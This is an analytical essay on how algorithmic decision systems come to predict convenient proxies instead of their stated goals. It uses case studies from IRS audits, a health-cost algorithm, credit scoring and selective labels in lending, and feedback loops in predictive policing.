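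The IRS's planning process doesn't clearly show whether the agency chooses these audits for convenience. The division that runs them uses a planning tool with four adjustable aims: more revenue, shorter audits, fewer audits that end without a change to the return, and more replies from taxpayers. Officials told GAO that they had chosen revenue in recent years, which suggests that convenience was not the only reason. But they had also noticed that a plan designed only to maximise revenue is much like one designed to shorten audits. In 2023, 78% of the planned audits in the office that handles refundable credits were of claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit. Maximising revenue within that workload does not involve reconsidering which kinds of unpaid tax to look for.

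### Unanswered letters that count as successes

Convenience has a clearer effect on the labels. Until 2024, a scoring model within the Dependent Database used past audits to predict which returns would end in a "change", meaning a correction to the return. The IRS refuses the credit and records a change when it is holding back a refund and the claimant never answers its letters, just as it does when an examiner finds an error. Each year from 2017 to 2022, 25% to 36% of the database's audits closed because the taxpayer did not respond.

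Suppose the IRS audits 100 people in each of two groups. In the first group, examiners find errors on 60 returns, clear 30 and hear nothing from 10 people. In the second, they find errors on 35 returns, clear 20 and hear nothing from 45 people. The agency's main measure of the database's performance is the share of audits that end without a change, which is 30% in the first group and 20% in the second. By that measure, the second group looks better to audit. But among the people who replied, examiners cleared 33% of the first group and 36% of the second.

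An unanswered audit takes little work and seems to confirm the suspicion, but the claimant may have moved house or struggled to understand the letter. GAO warned that by planning from past results, the IRS could end up selecting people who are unlikely to reply instead of people who owe tax. IRS research found that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply than others. Officials accepted that some of the people who don't reply are probably entitled to the credit, but said earlier research had not pointed to a large number. The size of the distortion is therefore uncertain.

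### What the IRS has changed

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, acknowledged the racial gap in audits. He told the Senate that the agency was considering whether to select returns on "broader tax issues" instead of overclaimed credits, according to LA Focus' *Report finds Blacks audited three to five times more than non-Black taxpayers*. In a second letter that September, the IRS (2023) promised far fewer audits of credits by mail. It had also adjusted how its risk scores use information about where children live, and was piloting two other ways of selecting returns.

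*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found that the division responsible for the credit began 86,521 audits of claimants in 2024, down from 183,607 in 2023. Over the same period, the division's other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107.

The target has changed less. In 2024 the IRS introduced a new scoring model, but it runs inside the existing Dependent Database. One of the pilots uses machine learning instead of the database's rules, but still selects returns by eligibility for refundable credits. The other looks for questionable business expenses on claimants' returns, and the IRS designed it partly to explore Elzayn and colleagues' finding. GAO's review of an early trial of the new scoring model found that fewer audits ended without a change, but a high share closed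 by default, a category that includes audits the taxpayer never answered.

The effect on the racial gap is unclear. In a letter published by the Treasury Department (2024), an advisory subcommittee said it lacked the data to judge whether the changes would work. TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goals for reducing the gap. In July 2026, GAO still listed all six of its recommendations as open, including one to calculate the share of audits that end without a change, both including and excluding audits that taxpayers did not answer. The latest IRS updates on that list were from January 2025.

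We can't tell from these reforms how much the cost of audits shaped the original target, because several pressures changed at about the same time. In 2022 Congress gave the IRS extra money, and the Treasury told it not to use that money to raise audit rates for households earning less than $400,000. The research on race appeared a few months later.

Cost pressure has since returned. The IRS shed thousands of employees, and its audits collected $3.5 billion less in the 2025 fiscal year, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* that the improper payment rate for refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025. Both trends could push the agency back towards cheap audits of credits, although the higher error rate does not prove that cutting those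 audits was a mistake.

### The health-cost algorithm

The best-known case of a badly chosen target comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and easier access to appointments. Places are limited, so many hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to find the patients who needed help most. The algorithm's target was each patient's future health-care cost.

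*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores for its programme, and asked doctors to consider others who scored above the 55th percentile. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But at the cutoff for the top 3%, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8.

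The difference arose because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Unequal access to care was one reason. A model that correctly predicted lower spending therefore gave Black patients lower scores. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until both groups were equally sick at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

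They also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of patients when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

The researchers then contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same problem. In this group, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together, the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Press reports identified the manufacturer as Optum, and New York State regulators wrote to its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, in October 2019 to demand that it investigate. The study also led to the wider audits behind the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*.

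Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues blame the choice of "convenient, seemingly effective proxies". Cost was convenient to measure because insurers record every payment in a standard form, whereas no field records how much help a patient needs. But there is little sign that the developers chose cost because expensive patients were easier for nurses to help.

The existing records also contained enough diagnoses to train a model on illness, so data availability does not fully explain the choice to predict cost. The organisations paying for care also had a financial reason to predict it, and some may have wanted to save money as much as to help the sickest patients.

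### How developers settle on a target

In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025) asked why developers build medical tools that cannot meet their stated goals. They searched two databases for papers published between January 2023 and June 2024 on decision-support tools that analyse the text of patients' records. Of the 72 results, 10 met their criteria. For each paper, they worked out the ideal target from the clinical goal and compared it with the target the developers had used.

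They found an invalid target in three of the 10 papers:

| Developers | Clinical goal | What the labels recorded | Goal that justified continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdel-Hafez and colleagues | Sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by the hospital's official criteria | Past decisions, which did not always follow those criteria | Saving time through automation |
| de Hond and colleagues | Detect depression in cancer patients earlier, because doctors often miss it | Depression that doctors had already recorded | Saving time through automation |
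| Fudickar and colleagues | Match patients with lower back pain to the best treatment | The treatment to which patients had been referred | Testing whether an extra source of data improved accuracy |

The developers of all three tools knew about the problem and discussed it in their papers. Each team had started with a particular dataset and decided that relabelling it or collecting a better one would take too much time or money. The back-pain team, for example, needed to follow patients long enough to see which treatments worked. A project can begin at once if it uses a label that already exists, much as a lender can use early repayments to judge a loan without waiting years. For these three tools, data availability explains the original target better than pressure to act does.

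Convenience had more influence on the decision to continue. All three teams kept their projects going by moving to goals that the data could support, including a publishable scientific result. The referral and depression tools were originally meant to make decisions both better and faster, but their developers kept only the goal of speed. Kernahan and colleagues point out that the developers did not discuss whether faster decisions were worth having if they were no better. The papers' summaries also obscured the change. The back-pain paper's abstract still described the model as "suggesting optimal treatments", although no one had checked whether the treatments were optimal.

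Finding invalid targets in three of 10 papers doesn't show how common they are, because the sample is small and specialised. Kernahan and colleagues also had to judge the targets from published descriptions, without full access to the data, so they may have missed problems in the other seven papers. A published paper also contains only the reasons its authors chose to give, so pressure from a hospital manager or a funder might never appear in it.

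Passi and Barocas watched a corporate data science team at work. One of the team's projects was for a business that sold car dealers the contact details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. The project's stated goal was to improve the quality of these leads, but nobody had defined quality. Dealers want to know whether a particular person will end up with a loan and a car. The team did not have good enough data on that, and came to use credit scores as the measure of quality.

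Missing data seems to have driven this choice too, but dealers can also easily act on a credit score, so pressure for actionable leads would have favored the same target. Passi and Barocas add that the team rarely considered explicitly whether one version of the problem would be fairer than another.

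## Lending: early results and outcomes that are never seen

The credit scores that Passi and Barocas's team used to measure the quality of car-loan leads are themselves predictions of a proxy. A lender wants to know whether lending to someone will pay off, but a credit score estimates only how likely a person with credit is to fall seriously behind on payments within a fixed period.

### What a credit score is trained on

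FICO builds its widely used score from two snapshots of each person's credit file, taken 24 months apart, according to its *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2*. The earlier snapshot supplies the input data, and the later one supplies the label, "good payer" or "bad payer", based on how the person handled their debts in between. FICO leaves out people with no repayments to observe in that window. Equifax's version of the score indicates the chance that someone will be more than 90 days late within the next 24 months, according to its *Product Overview*.

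Lenders have good reasons to use this target. Payment records already exist, and the outcome is a clear yes or no that is known within two years, even for a 25-year mortgage. A longer window would capture more defaults, but developers would then have to train on older loans. Default is also useful to predict because it is often why a loan loses money.

But the label doesn't show whether the borrower could afford the loan, since someone who makes every payment by skipping meals counts as a good payer. It also doesn't show whether the loan left the borrower better off.

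A default label can also be a poor guide to profit. Suppose a borrower takes £300 and owes £30 a week for 20 weeks. If she stops paying after 15 weeks, she has defaulted, but she has paid £450 and the lender is £150 ahead before costs. If she stops after three weeks, the lender loses £210. Both loans are labelled as defaults. *FSL-BDP* (2026), a paper on modelling credit risk, notes that researchers and lenders still typically ignore the timing of defaults.

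Profit scoring predicts a loan's return instead of its chance of default. *Improving Investment Suggestions for Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Lending* (2020) compared the two approaches on loans that individual investors fund through a website. Returns varied much more among defaulted loans than among repaid ones, and some defaulted loans earned more than repaid ones.

### A lender that judged its staff on early defaults

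*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) shows what can happen when a lender rewards early results. The lender was a British company with 24 branches that made small loans to people with poor credit. People, not a model, decided who got a loan. The average first loan was about £290 for five and a half months, at an annual interest rate of about 660%. After a month, borrowers in good standing could top up their loan to the original amount. Most of the company's profit came from these top-ups over the next one to two years. Repayment of the first loan explained only about a quarter of the variation in long-run profit.

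The loan examiners had little reason to think that far ahead. They earned a salary plus a bonus that rose with the number of loans they issued and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months. Six-month staff turnover was 62%, so a bonus based on long-run profit would have come too late for many of them. In an earlier version of the paper, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2018) add that waiting one to two years to judge an examiner seemed infeasible.

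The researchers tested whether examiners held some groups to a stricter standard by looking at borderline applicants, who would get a loan from a lenient examiner but not a strict one. If the standard is the same for everyone, borderline applicants from each group should be equally profitable. Comparing all borrowers would not work, because one group may contain more excellent customers.

The company assigned first-time applicants to examiners by rotation, although it matched immigrants with examiners of the same background. Lenient and strict examiners therefore saw similar people. Suppose a lenient examiner lends to 70 of 100 applicants and a strict one to 60, and the lenient examiner's loans earn £3,000 more in total. The ten extra borrowers must account for the difference, so a borderline borrower earns the company about £300.

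Dobbie and colleagues applied this reasoning to 45,507 applications and 254 examiners:

| Borderline borrowers | Long-run profit per borrower | Share who defaulted on the first loan |
|---|---|---|
| Native-born | £197 | 45% |
| Immigrant | £767 | 43% |
| Younger | £340 | 50% |
| Older | £688 | 35% |
| Men | £171 | 51% |
| Women | £161 | 43% |

Examiners were biased against immigrants and older people when the measure was long-run profit, but none of the gaps was statistically significant when the measure was default on the first loan, which was close to what the examiners' bonus depended on.

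Dobbie and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Let L be the long-run profit that an examiner expects from an applicant, and let β be how strongly long-run profit shows up in early results for the applicant's group. The examiner's expected bonus is bβL, where b is the bonus rate, and she approves the loan if this is at least t, her cost of approving it. The long-run profit an applicant needs is therefore

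L ≥ t / (bβ).

If β is half as large for immigrants, an immigrant must offer twice the expected profit to get the same loan, even if the examiner is not prejudiced. β may be lower for immigrants and older people because they had less money to fall back on, so an unexpected bill made them miss an early payment. They did have lower credit scores than others with the same income, but the researchers lacked the data to test this explanation further.

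The evidence against prejudice is weaker than it may appear from the table. The default gaps have margins of error of about 20 percentage points or more. Older borderline borrowers also defaulted 14 points less often than younger ones, which is what prejudice against older people would produce. The incentive explanation is more convincing for immigrants, because their default gap was small and their examiners shared their background.

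Examiners' choices also matched what their bonus rewarded. The second most lenient fifth of examiners rejected an extra 8.5% of applicants compared with the most lenient fifth. This lowered the default rate by 2.3 percentage points but reduced long-run profit by £29 per applicant. Rejecting the same number of applicants at random would have been more profitable.

This evidence of cause is more direct than in the tax and health-cost cases because the researchers knew what the company paid its staff to do. But they had no comparison group of examiners whose bonuses depended on long-run outcomes, so they inferred the bonus's effect from the pattern of decisions.

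### What a model would learn from each measure

The drift at this company was in human decisions. A model trained on early defaults would serve much the same goal as the examiners and could do so more effectively. When Dobbie and colleagues simulated such a model, it cut the default rate by 4.8 percentage points while turning away the same extra 8.5% of applicants. But among people with the same predicted risk of default, predicted long-run profit was £38 higher for immigrants and £24 higher for older applicants. A lender that ranked people by early default would therefore undervalue both groups, even if its model predicted default accurately.

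They also trained a model on long-run profit. With the same number of extra refusals, it would have raised profit by £38 per applicant. Using it for every decision would have raised profit by 21% overall and by 61% among borderline applicants, with no sign of bias against any of the groups. These last two figures may be too high, because the simulation used the model's own predictions in place of actual profits for people who never took out a loan.

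Because this company earned most of its money from top-ups, a profit model would favour people likely to keep borrowing at very high interest rates. The study did not measure whether those customers benefited.

### Repayments that nobody can observe

Whichever target a lender chooses, it learns the outcome only for people who borrowed. Let X be the data recorded on an application, let Y be 1 if the applicant would default, and let A be 1 if the lender approves the loan. The lender wants to know P(Y = 1 | X), the risk for everyone with those data. Its records show P(Y = 1 | X, A = 1), the risk among those it approved. By Bayes' rule,

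P(Y = 1 | X, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X) × P(A = 1 | X, Y = 1) / P(A = 1 | X).

The two risks are equal if approval depends only on X and chance. They differ if a loan officer also uses information that predicts repayment but never enters the records.

For example, take 1,000 applicants whose forms look identical. In the interview, the officer learns that half have steady jobs and half have irregular work, but does not record it:

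| | Applicants | Would default | Approved | Approved and default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 500 | 50 | 400 | 40 |
| Irregular work | 500 | 200 | 100 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 250 (25%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

A model trained on the approved loans would put everyone's risk at 16%. If the lender then replaced the officer with the model and approved all 1,000 people, it would expect 160 defaults and get 250.

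Even if approval depends only on X, the model has no examples of people the lender always refuses. FICO looked at people whose credit files contained only debts in collection or adverse public records, such as court judgments. Only 18.8% of them had a repayment record over the next two years. They had probably got credit by proving a high income or accepting a tightly controlled product, so FICO warns that a score based on them would make the other 81.2% look safer than they are.

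Rejected applicants, whose repayment is never observed, can far outnumber borrowers. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 data from LendingClub, an American online lender that issued 53,367 loans and rejected 337,277 applications. About 16% of the issued loans defaulted. Without further assumptions, if LendingClub had lent to every applicant, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2% to 89%. The two groups' application data also differ slightly, because the records give the amount requested for rejected applications but may give an amount already reduced by staff for issued loans.

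Selective labels distort testing as well as training. In *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues simulated a lender that tested its model only on people it had already accepted. Based on that test, the lender would expect about 1% of the loans it planned to make to go bad, but the true figure was about 21%. Retraining does not necessarily help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a case in which the accepted people all have the same outcome, so retraining on them pushes the model to the most extreme setting available.

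### Guessing the missing outcomes

Lenders have long tried to fill this gap with reject inference, which means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. These estimates are hard to check, but Kozodoi and colleagues could check them because Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused. Of these loans, 66% went bad, meaning that the borrower was behind for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of loans approved in the usual way.

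The researchers trained models using several kinds of reject inference and tested them on the random sample. The last column shows the share of bad loans if the lender accepted only the safest 20% to 40% of applicants:

| Method | Treatment of refused applicants | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring them | Train only on accepted applicants | 23.9% |
| Labelling all as bad | Assume that none would have repaid | 31.4% |
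| Hard cutoff | Label each as good or bad according to predicted risk | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | Group them by predicted risk and label a share of each group as bad | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | Give more weight to accepted applicants who are typical of all applicants | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | Label only a carefully selected few | 22.1% |

Reweighting and bias-aware self-learning did better than ignoring refused applicants, and the other three methods did worse. Bias-aware self-learning, which Kozodoi and colleagues designed, did best, but it cut the share of bad loans by less than two percentage points. The basic difficulty is that guesses about how refused applicants would have repaid usually come from a model trained on accepted applicants, so they tend to repeat its mistakes. They also cannot recover what a loan officer noticed but did not write down. Parcelling lets the lender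 assume that refused applicants are riskier than they look, but the lender has to know how much riskier.

Rough guesses were more valuable for testing a model than for training one. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that using the guesses to choose how many applicants to accept would add about $29 of profit on an average loan of $375, compared with $3 from better training. These figures assume that the lender loses half of what it is owed when a borrower defaults.

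### Lending to people who would normally be refused

The direct way to learn about refused applicants is to lend to some of them. Lenders rarely do this, and Monedo's experience suggests why, as two-thirds of the loans it made at random went bad. A cheaper option is to experiment only with applicants who narrowly miss approval.

*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) studied a South African company that charged 200% a year for four-month loans. Its managers suspected that branch staff were too strict. From 787 applicants whom loan officers had rejected but did not consider hopeless, a computer randomly selected 325 for approval. Much like the British examiners, the officers had financial incentives to avoid risk, and they approved only 53% of those selected.

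Of the borrowers who got these extra loans, 71.5% repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of new borrowers approved in the usual way. The extra loans earned an average profit of about $32 each, though Karlan and Zinman stress that this estimate is rough. They were less profitable than ordinary loans, but the company had been turning away customers who would have made it money.

The two experiments tested different people, so their seemingly opposite results can both be true. Monedo's sample represented everyone who applied, whereas the South African sample excluded 705 applicants whom officers considered hopeless. A lender relying on its own records can underestimate the risk of its applicants as a whole and still overlook good customers just below the cutoff.

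### When profit is the goal

A lender can reasonably reply that its goal is profit, because it bears the losses when people don't repay and will eventually have nothing to lend if it ignores profit. If profit is its stated goal, training a model on profit is not drift. At the British company, training on profit would have corrected the drift that the bonus caused.

The same reasoning applies to how easily a lender can collect a debt. Lenders commonly estimate their expected loss as

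probability of default × share of the debt lost after default × amount owed at default.

If two people are equally likely to default, the lender will prefer the one from whom it can recover more. This preference is convenient, but it also reduces the lender's losses. It would become drift if the lender gave ease of collection more weight than the savings justified.

Profit may also be compatible with the borrower's interests. Some argue that people borrow only when they expect to benefit, though critics usually object that people misjudge the cost of credit or give too much weight to the present. In South Africa, Karlan and Zinman surveyed loan applicants six to twelve months after they applied. Applicants the computer had selected for approval were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job than the others and about 6 points less likely to report hunger in their household. Their mental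 health was somewhat worse, mainly because of stress. On average the loans seem to have helped, but the study covered only borderline applicants at one company, and Dobbie and colleagues consider the welfare effects of high-cost credit largely unknown.

Altiorem's *Profits and social impacts* summarises a study of borderline loan applicants in three countries, which found a significant trade-off between profit and access to credit. Selecting applicants by predicted profit would have raised lenders' average profit margins by 7.4 percentage points in South Africa and 8.6 in the Philippines, but in Bosnia the models could not reliably identify the most profitable applicants.

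In *Mindsets and Management* (2025), an interview study of AI and women's access to finance, some interviewees said that credit models estimate a customer's "lifetime value" as well as the risk of default. The study suggests that this could favour men, who tend to have higher incomes and take larger loans, and who reportedly pay late more often, which can earn the lender more. It did not measure the effect. It also found that people in the industry often describe such choices as good practice for sustainable lending rather than as value judgements. A lender that says its score measures how reliably people repay, but ranks them by lifetime value, has drifted from its stated goal even if the model does what its managers want.

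## Policing: learning from crime found where officers were sent

Police data has the same selective-label problem as lending data, because police rarely hear about a drug sale on a street where no officer was looking. But victims report burglaries and stolen cars wherever they happen, so how much the problem distorts a forecast depends on which crimes are in its data.

*Stuck in a Pattern* (Robinson and Koepke, 2016) uses "predictive policing" to mean computer systems that forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. Location forecasts appear as small boxes on a map, and officers patrol those areas between emergency calls.

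### Boxes that a patrol can cover

PredPol, which university researchers in Los Angeles released in 2011, is one of the best-known products. Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the method behind it, which comes from the study of earthquakes. Each crime raises the risk of another one in the same place for a while, much as an earthquake sets off aftershocks. The expected rate of crime in box n at time t is

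λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω exp(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μₙ is the box's long-run rate and the sum runs over its past crimes, which happened at times tᵢ. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω is how quickly the extra risk fades. In a trial in Los Angeles, the software re-estimated these numbers every morning from the past year's records and listed the 20 riskiest boxes, usually for each 12-hour shift.

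The needs of patrol officers shaped much of the design. Mohler and colleagues made each box 150 metres square, about the size of a city block in one part of Los Angeles. They note that many small boxes are harder to patrol than a few large ones. The trial covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which made up 55% of reported crime in the area.

HunchLab, a rival product from the Philadelphia company Azavea, gave police more control. Azavea's *NYPD Predictive Policing Questionnaire Response* says the boxes could be as small as 50 metres across, but asks, "Does telling an officer to go to a 25-foot area make sense?" Police could choose how often the map changed during a shift. They could also leave out domestic incidents, or separate street-level burglaries from those on higher floors, which a passing patrol is unlikely to prevent.

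HunchLab also let police weight crimes by severity and by how far patrols could prevent them. Upturn, a research group that reviewed the software, also describes these settings. A department could base severity on published estimates of what each crime costs society or on the length of the usual prison sentence. Azavea called the choice "a rather moral question". For the other setting, patrol efficacy, the department entered how much it believed patrols would reduce each type of crime. The software then put boxes where "the most important, preventable crimes" were likely.

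Suppose that HunchLab predicts 0.05 thefts from cars at a car park and 0.02 assaults at a block of flats during one shift. The car park ranks first by number of predicted crimes. If the department counts an assault as 10 times as serious as a theft, the flats score 0.20 against 0.05 and rank first. If it also believes that patrols prevent half of the thefts but only 5% of the assaults, which mostly happen indoors, the scores become 0.025 for the car park and 0.010 for the flats, and the car park ranks first again.

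This is close to ranking cases by the benefit of acting on them. Azavea's *HunchLab* (2014) says that the system also accounted for effort, sorting areas by forecast crime "per unit of patrol effort". But the efficacy figures were beliefs, and a department that disliked dealing with some type of crime could enter a low figure for it. It is unclear how much the weights changed where the boxes were placed in any real city.

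### What PredPol learned from

PredPol and its critics disagree about the data its software used. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) say that it used both crimes that residents reported and crimes that officers discovered on patrol. The company's chief executive told the investigative technology news outlet The Markup (2021) that some areas received more predictions because people there reported more crime.

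Both accounts are partly right. In the Los Angeles trial, the software took in each new report of the three property offences, and Mohler and colleagues describe no use of arrests. Victims report most such crimes. But each police department chose which offences to forecast. The company advised against forecasting offences that have no clear victim and depend on an officer's discretion, yet The Markup found nearly 9,600 predictions of drug offences in Piscataway, New Jersey. The argument about feedback therefore applies strongly to Piscataway's drug forecasts and much less to burglary forecasts in Los Angeles.

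At least one seller of patrol software, SoundThinking, accepts the argument. Its *A Citizen's Guide to ResourceRouter* (2021) says that the software leaves out drug use, vandalism and traffic stops because they can create feedback loops. The software also shows officers a 15-minute timer so that they do not spend too long in one place.

Using only victims' reports does not remove all bias, because people in some areas report a smaller share of crimes. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá that used only such reports. The models marked fewer hot spots in districts where victims seldom went to the police, whatever the true crime rate.

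### Two areas and an urn

Ensign and colleagues built a simple model of what happens when software learns from crimes found by the patrols it directs. In it, an urn holds a red ball for every recorded crime in area A and a black ball for every one in area B. Each day the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the matching area, and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

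If the two areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols in the urn model depends on the starting records and on luck, so it doesn't show that the rates are equal. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely, including one that sends the officer to A nine days in ten.

If the rates differ even slightly, the area with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues give the example of an officer who finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. A simplified version shows why B wins. Suppose the police make 1,000 visits a month and divide them in proportion to the crimes they found the month before:

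| Month | Visits to A | Visits to B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 13 | 242 | 758 | 24 | 83 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |

The first month's records correctly put 52.4% of crime in B. But in the second month, officers find more crime in B both because more occurs there and because they go there more often. The ratio of B's visits to A's grows by 10% every month. The urn model changes more slowly because it keeps all its old records, but it reaches the same result.

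Whether this is drift depends on the police force's goal. Ensign and colleagues assume that an area with 52.4% of the crime should get 52.4% of the patrols. A force that only wanted to find as many crimes as possible would be right to send all its officers to B, as long as extra visits kept finding crime at the same rate. But that would leave nearly half of the crime without a patrol, so it would not suit a force that says it protects the whole city.

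### What residents' reports change

Reports from residents arrive from both areas, wherever the officer is. Let w_d be the weight that the model gives to discovered crimes and w_r the weight it gives to reported ones, with the two adding up to 1. Ensign and colleagues assume that both kinds of record reflect the true crime rates, λ_A and λ_B. If s is A's true share of crime, then A's long-run share of patrols is

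x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − sκ], where κ = w_r(λ_A + λ_B) / (w_d(λ_B − λ_A)).

With rates of 10% and 11%, this gives:

| Weight on discovered crimes | Weight on reported crimes | Patrols sent to B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 53.6% |
| 0% | 100% | 52.4% (the correct share) |

Including even a few crimes reported by residents stops the runaway feedback. Weighting reported and discovered crime equally leaves only a small error, though it grows as the areas' crime rates diverge. With equal weights and rates of 10% in area A and 20% in the other area, A gets 26.8% of the patrols although it has 33.3% of the crime. Ensign and colleagues note that this is awkward for predictive policing, which is most valuable when areas differ.

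One correction is to discard some of the records of discovered crimes. For two areas, A and B, the police keep each record from A with a probability equal to B's share of patrols, and each record from B with a probability equal to A's share. Suppose officers make 900 visits to A and find 90 crimes, and make 100 visits to B and find 11. The police keep 10% of A's records, which is 9 on average, and 90% of B's, which is 9.9. The ratio of 9 to 9.9 matches the ratio of the true crime rates, 10% to 11%, so the extra visits to A no longer skew the data.

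When the data also include residents' reports, the police remove some records, but only of crimes officers discovered, and give reports from the unvisited area full weight. The correction only filters the input data, so the forecasting software does not need to change, but the police must know where their officers actually went. It cannot fix differences in how readily residents report crime or how hard officers look for it.

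### The Oakland simulation

Concern about these loops grew after Kristian Lum and William Isaac published a simulation of predictive policing in Oakland, California, in 2016. They ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's police records of drug crime and compared its forecasts with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on public health surveys. The algorithm would have sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. When Lum and Isaac added the crimes that the extra patrols would discover, the forecasts moved further from the estimated pattern of drug use.

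Ensign and colleagues reused these data in their urn model. The area with the most police records had 609 recorded drug incidents, and a randomly chosen area had seven. Yet estimated drug crimes per day were 3.69 in the first area and 2.36 in the second, so the first should have received 61% of the patrols. It received 100% when the model used only discovered crimes, and its share settled close to 61% with the correction.

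They also ran 300 one-year simulations of PredPol's algorithm itself. Its forecasts varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right split. After the correction, the forecasts varied around that split.

Oakland did not use these forecasts to direct patrols, and the company told police to leave out offences like drug crime. The simulation is good evidence of what the algorithm can do with drug crime records, but it doesn't show how PredPol behaved in cities that forecast burglary. The simulation also did not compare PredPol with the simpler maps police already used.

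### The Baltimore simulation

Semsar and colleagues made that comparison for Baltimore, whose police began using predictive software around 2018. They tested their own version of PredPol's published model against two hot-spot maps. These maps place a smooth bump over each past crime and add up the bumps, so places with many crimes stand out. One map used a month of records and the other a year, as PredPol did.

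The simulation began on 1 January 2019 and ran for 300 days. Each day, the system under test placed the officers, and the simulation then determined which of that day's real recorded crimes they detected. Each officer in the neighbourhood where a crime occurred had a 50% chance of detecting it, so k officers had a chance of 1 − 0.5ᵏ, or 87.5% for three officers. The system then added the detected crimes to its records and placed the officers for the next day.

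Semsar and colleagues ran each of eight settings 20 times. They used either 40 or 400 officers, and either all crimes or only aggravated assaults. In half of the settings the system learned only from detected crimes, and in the other half residents also reported 40% of crimes. Accuracy was the share of all crimes that officers detected. They measured fairness by comparing patrols in Black and White neighbourhoods, and by how unevenly patrols were spread across individual neighbourhoods. They calculated each fairness measure for patrols alone and for patrols relative to crime.

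Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol was the most accurate system in seven of the eight settings. It had the smallest racial gap in patrols in five settings and the smallest gap relative to crime in six. It also spread patrols most evenly across neighbourhoods in six. The one-year map usually had the largest racial gap, and the one-month map always spread patrols least evenly across neighbourhoods.

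PredPol's advantage shrank with time. On the first day it was the most accurate system in four settings, but by the last day the one-year map was the most accurate in six. PredPol also became less fair in more of the settings:

| Settings (out of 8) in which fairness got worse | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenness across neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in patrols relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
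| Racial gap in patrols | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The direction of the racial bias depended on the data. Training PredPol on aggravated assaults moved patrols towards Black neighbourhoods, while training it on all crimes moved them towards White ones in most settings. The areas over-policed with the all-crimes data included Mount Vernon and Canton. Some racial gaps narrowed, but only because patrols were moving from one group's neighbourhoods to the other's. Semsar and colleagues warn that those gaps could have widened again in a longer run.

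These results favour PredPol over the older maps in the short term, but they don't show which is better over several years. The simulation treats recorded crimes as if they were all the crimes that happened. If Baltimore's police had overlooked crime in some neighbourhoods before 2019, a system that missed the same crime would still look accurate. The simulation also assumes that residents report crime equally often everywhere and that patrols never deter anyone.

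Deterrence pushes the records in the opposite direction. If a patrol scares off burglars, the area has fewer burglaries on record, and the software may rate it as safe. Azavea gave this as a reason to include information such as the location of bars, which does not change when patrols succeed.

### Trials on real streets

The Los Angeles trial tested whether PredPol's method reduced crime. Each day, the software and a police analyst each chose a set of boxes, and a random draw decided which set the officers would get. The officers didn't know there were two kinds of map. The trial covered three police divisions and 510 days between 2011 and 2013.

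The software was clearly better at forecasting than the analyst. In one division, Mohler and colleagues tested each map on days when officers did not have it, so that patrols could not affect the result. The software's boxes contained 4.7% of crimes and the analyst's 2.1%. In two districts of Kent, England, the software predicted 1.4 and 1.7 times as many crimes as the analyst did.

The effect on crime is less certain. Mohler and colleagues fitted the equation

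crimes per day = μ + β × minutes of patrol in the boxes.

On days with the software's map, β was −0.00098, or about one crime fewer for every 1,000 minutes of patrol. At the average amount of patrol, this is 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, a 7.4% drop. On days with the analyst's map, β was −0.00047, which was not statistically significant.

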